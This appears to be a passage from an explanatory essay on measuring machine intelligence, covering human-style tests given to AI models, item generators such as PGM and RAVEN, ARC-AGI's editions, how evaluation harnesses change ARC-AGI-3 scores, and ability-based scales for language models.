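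The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. When a model had to be right on every variation and every repetition, the same five averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best of them as GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%. The least reliable models fell much further. One could solve nearly every family of questions at least once in several tries, but only 18.6% consistently.

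Part of the drop among the best models comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). People also make mistakes on easy questions, so scoring below 100% is not unique to machines.

The choice of questions matters more. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, which is also how CAPTCHA designers choose their puzzles. The failure rates therefore overstate how often models get simple questions wrong in general. They do show that the weaknesses persisted in newer models, since GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of the five used to choose the questions.

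The weaknesses are also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these mistakes than with text. On everyday trick questions in text, models have roughly caught up with people. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a benchmark of more than 200 such questions. A claim on its website that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out.

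We can assume that a person who solves 35 difficult matrices by looking at them can also count mugs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 35 from the images, but its later version still failed about one family in thirteen on Humanity's First Exam. The matrices still test whether a model can find the rule in a set of figures, but they are a poor guide to how reliably it will read an ordinary picture.

### Testing each ability separately

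If one ability does not guarantee another, a natural response is to test them all. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Definition of AGI*, where they define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They derive ten areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and weight them equally in the total score. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed.

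GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A psychologist who gives an adult Raven's matrices can assume that the person will remember the session next week, but that assumption would be wrong for GPT-5.

This is the best modern case for borrowing from human intelligence research. The theory provides a list of abilities to check, so researchers don't test only what machines are good at. It also uses human performance as the standard to reach, so researchers don't have to compare each model with an average machine. The total score is less useful than the list, because weighting the abilities equally is a choice and two models that both score 57% could be weak in quite different abilities.

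Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor like the g factor in people. Hernández-Orallo found something similar with far fewer models, whose ability on the series test correlated at 0.76 with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI.

The number of factors is less certain. Burnell, Hao, Conway and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the data better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

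Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had left open whether machines have such a factor, and these studies give a partial answer for language models. A general factor could arise simply because some models are bigger and have more training than others, which helps with almost everything. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on their general factor, but left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired expertise. Many publicly available models are also modified copies of one another, so a sample of 591 models provides far fewer than 591 independent cases. Correlations across models can also miss a large weakness that all the models share. If every model is weak at storing memories, for example, the correlations will hardly reflect it.

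In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) reject the use of human tests to evaluate AI. Like Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, they doubt that measurements made on people carry over to machines, and they ask for new evidence of what a human test measures in a language model. Contamination adds to the doubt, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers.

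Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reasonably ask for evidence, but some of it can come from giving models human tests and checking what else the scores predict. Models that score high on one test tend to score high on others. For a particular use, such as reading labels in photographs, developers would have to test the model on that task, and do so enough times to catch occasional failures.

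## How the survey says tests for machines should be built

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ended their survey with advice for anyone who still wanted to evaluate machines with intelligence tests. Most of it is meant to make writing a program that can do only the test more work than it's worth.

### The advice and the reasons for it

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted tests to use item generators instead of a fixed collection of items, because a builder can tune a program to a fixed collection and a system that learns can memorise it. An item generator is a program that produces new items of a given kind on demand.

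Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also wanted tests to include many kinds of item. Developers had hard-coded part or most of the solution even for tasks that were supposed to be general, and this takes less work when the test is narrower. A student could build a big switch that chooses among three routines, but one with several hundred would take years.

A determined team could still write a routine for each of several hundred problem types if it had the list. The survey therefore proposed combining existing types to make new ones. For instance, a letter series and an odd-one-out item could become a question about which of four series follows a different rule from the rest. More ambitiously, a program could generate new types of problem as well as individual items, which would supply the unseen types that Detterman's harder level needed.

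Presentation should vary because surface features can reveal the type of item, as keywords did for Sanghi and Dowe's program. Difficulty should also vary, because if a test concentrates on the hardest items of one kind, builders may specialise in that kind even more.

Finally, the survey called for a theory of which abilities each item requires, so that items can be sorted by ability. Psychologists use factor analysis for this, which groups together the tests on which the same people do well, but those correlations may not hold for machines.

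Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had a practical complaint too. Many intelligence tests are not public, so builders had often used their own versions of the items, which makes the results hard to compare. They proposed a shared benchmark with competitions and a record of how machines and people had done. It should have five properties:

- **Broad:** it includes a wide range of tests.
- **Standard:** it uses a general protocol for inputs and outputs.
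- **Characterised:** a catalogue gives each problem's difficulty and the abilities it covers.
- **Available:** researchers can get the problems from a website or library.
- **Renewed:** new items keep appearing, so that systems cannot learn the answers by rote.

Making test items public conflicts with keeping them new, because developers can fit their programs to published items. Item generators seem to resolve this, since anyone can have the generator without knowing which item it will produce next.

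### Difficulty without a norm population

Hernández-Orallo had already worked out a theory of difficulty for one kind of item in the late 1990s. The C-test (for "comprehension") consists of letter series in the style of Simon and Kotovsky, but a computer generates them and assigns each one a difficulty, k. To define k, imagine every program that could print the series. Each program has a cost, which is its length plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run:

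k = the smallest value of (length of program + log of running time)

The measure counts running time as well as program length because no method can find the shortest program for every series, and including the running time makes the problem computable. Hernández-Orallo's 2026 scale for series completion uses the same sum, but replaces the program's length with a language model's estimate.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give examples in *Measuring universal intelligence*. The series *a, d, g, j* has a k of 9 and continues with *m*, because each step moves three letters forward. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a k of 12. It alternates between a series that moves backwards through the alphabet (*a, z, y, x*) and one that moves forward two letters at a time (*a, c, e*), so the next letter is *g*.

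A series can always continue in more than one way. For example, *a, d, g, j* could continue with *m*, if each letter is three places after the last, or with *a*, if the series repeats. The repeating rule is more complicated because it has to list all four letters. The C-test includes a series only if no alternative to its simplest rule is similarly complex, which gives test-takers a fair reason to prefer one answer.

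One weakness of the definition is that k depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long string but could matter a lot for one of seven letters. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say their restrictions on the series reduced this problem but did not remove it.

People's results on the C-test correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test, which is good evidence that k captures something about difficulty, since nobody had used human results to calculate it. The plan was to give the C-test to machines next. But then Sanghi and Dowe's program appeared, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded from it that the C-test could measure only part of intelligence at best. Even with a better measure of difficulty, a program built only to solve letter series could still do well on the test.

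### Training on the generator

Soon after the survey, in 2018, David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind used an item generator on a large scale. Their paper, *Measuring Abstract Reasoning in Neural Networks*, introduced PGM, a generated set of matrix problems. It had 1.2 million problems for training and others for testing. Their best network, trained only on the correct answers, solved 62.6% of new problems, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight options.

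The network could not have memorised those answers, so in that sense the generator worked. But Barrett's team also ran a harder version, in which the colours and sizes of the shapes came from the lower half of their ranges in training and from the upper half in the test. The score fell to 17.2%. The network had learned to solve problems from one range of one generator, and the generator had made this possible by supplying more than a million practice problems, far more than any person works through before taking Raven's test.

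RAVEN, a set of 70,000 generated problems that Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, had a different fault. Its generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black square, the wrong options might be a large white square, a large grey square, a small black square, a medium black square, and a large black circle, triangle and pentagon. Six of the eight options are then large, six are black and five are squares. Anyone who picks the most common size, colour and shape gets the right answer without looking at the matrix.

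Sheng Hu and colleagues trained neural networks on the eight answer options with the matrix hidden, and the networks still chose correctly most of the time. The team then built a corrected version of the test in which the options alone don't reveal the answer, and the same networks did about as well as guessing.

So test-builders who use generators should also check that a solver fails when it can't see the question, and should limit, or at least report, how much practice a system gets from the generator. The survey's more ambitious proposal, a generator of new kinds of problem, would have helped with PGM. Few builders have attempted one, probably because it is hard to invent new kinds of problem automatically.

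### ARC-AGI and the five properties

The best-known attempt to test machines on unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He thought a test should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, accounting for its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had.

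An ARC item shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The items require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. The solver has to draw the answer cell by cell, so RAVEN's flaw cannot occur. Chollet wrote the items by hand because a machine can learn the regularities of a generator. Writing items by hand goes against the survey's advice, but the results on PGM support Chollet's choice.

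The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, was effectively solved in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with 91.25% on the private items, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. General models had also reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

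These two scores mean different things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the competition entries as "purpose-built", and they run under strict limits on computing. Chen's result is a large advance in method, but Chen deserves part of the credit for solving the puzzles, as the designers of earlier programs did. GPT-6.2 does a great deal besides grid puzzles. Its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles, but they did not build it to solve them.

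ARC-AGI falls furthest short of the survey's proposal in breadth. The rules vary widely, but the first two editions contain only one kind of item, and a specialized model can still do fairly well. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Such a model probably can't do much else.

The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test exploration, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning. The games cover more abilities than a static puzzle does, though all the items are still games on a grid.

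ARC-AGI is partly characterised. ARC Prize sets the difficulty of the games by testing people, and says that people can solve all of them. This shows that the games are fair, but it again makes difficulty depend on a human population, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

It meets the demand for availability fairly well. Anyone can play the 25 public demonstration games, and the winning competition programs are open source. The items that count towards official scores stay hidden, which is a sensible compromise.

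Renewing the tests has been harder. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score for a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By early September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. ARC Prize plans a fourth edition for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, but people who design games by hand will struggle to keep ahead of models that master an edition in six months.

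### One model, two scores

The survey's remaining property, a standard protocol, has proved more important than could have been foreseen in 2016. The 99.9% score depends on the harness, the software that presents the test items and controls what the model can store and reuse. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many moves, and the model gets a new request for each one. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

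OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In it, two researchers describe how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

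The gap has persisted in newer models. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's overall table doesn't list the harness for the last figure, but the other models' entries match their adapter scores. If the last figure is also an adapter score, Claude Fable 5.2 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about two points with the adapter, though it leads by about 11 on the standard harness.

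Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including the outlet's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

The title of Constantin's article goes too far, though. According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model reuse its own work, but the model still has to discover the rules. GPT-6 Astra gained more from remembering earlier moves than from reasoning longer. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning turned off, compared with 38.6% at medium reasoning and 62.7% at maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

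Some harnesses supply part of the method. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. In July, their scores on the public games were about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the official harness. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the totals. The larger problem is that the designers chose the strategy. In Kunda's terms, they supplied one of the four components of a problem-solving program, so the scores partly reflect their work.

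The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard set-up by arguing that comparisons are fair only without provider-specific settings. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the same interface may not suit models trained to work in different ways equally well. The standard set-up is also a poor basis for comparing models with people, who remember their last move without writing it down. OpenAI's preferred settings show what customers get from the product, but a company has a strong incentive to choose settings that suit its own model.

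The survey called for a protocol for inputs and outputs, which was enough for a program that read one matrix and gave one answer. A test with many steps also needs a rule about what the test-taker keeps from one step to the next. No single rule suits every purpose, so the best practice is to run the test with two harnesses and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, and 100% means reaching that baseline on every level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was clearly better than most people at these games.

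### Tests for any kind of mind

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues wanted more than a better benchmark for AI. They expected many kinds of machine with various mental abilities, and they thought researchers would need to compare them with humans and other animals. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had proposed a discipline for this called universal psychometrics, the study of tests valid for humans, other animals and machines.

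Such tests can't rely on instructions. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and can press one of three buttons. If it presses the button that matches the cell, it gets a banana. A person or a program could take the same test with a different reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed giving each test-taker a series of such environments and adjusting the difficulty based on its results. The examiner could stop at any time and have an approximate score.

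Researchers gave an early, simple prototype of this kind of test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns from rewards, and the two did about equally well. Q-learning is not as intelligent as a person, so the prototype was missing most of what separates them. ARC-AGI-3 resembles this kind of test because its players also have to find out what to do by acting.

Hernández-Orallo and others have since taken a more practical route. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo had called for measuring abilities instead of performance on tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this for language models, with 18 scales that cover abilities such as logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and knowing what one doesn't know. For each scale, a written rubric describes what an item at each level demands.

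The method has three steps. First, a language model, GPT-4o, rates each item's demands on every scale from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). Second, the researchers look at how the success of the model being tested falls as the demand on one scale rises, and take the level at which it succeeds half the time as its ability on that scale. A model might reach level 4 in logical reasoning and level 2 in knowledge of social science, for example. Third, a separate program learns to predict from an item's demands whether the model will get it right.

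The researchers applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. Its predictions were better than those of programs that learned directly from the text of the items, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The method comes closer than ARC-AGI to what the survey meant by "characterised". The levels come from rubrics and do not depend on which people or machines take the test. They can also be assigned to items from existing benchmarks. *Scales++* (2025) reduces the amount of testing by using the ratings to choose a small set of items that can stand in for a whole benchmark.

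The scales still draw partly on human psychology, because the researchers deliberately chose abilities that are meaningful to people, and a machine may have weaknesses that these abilities don't cover. For example, counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them requires almost no knowledge or reasoning, and none of the scales that *Scales++* lists covers reading a picture. A model with a strong profile should therefore answer correctly, but some of the best models got similar questions wrong.
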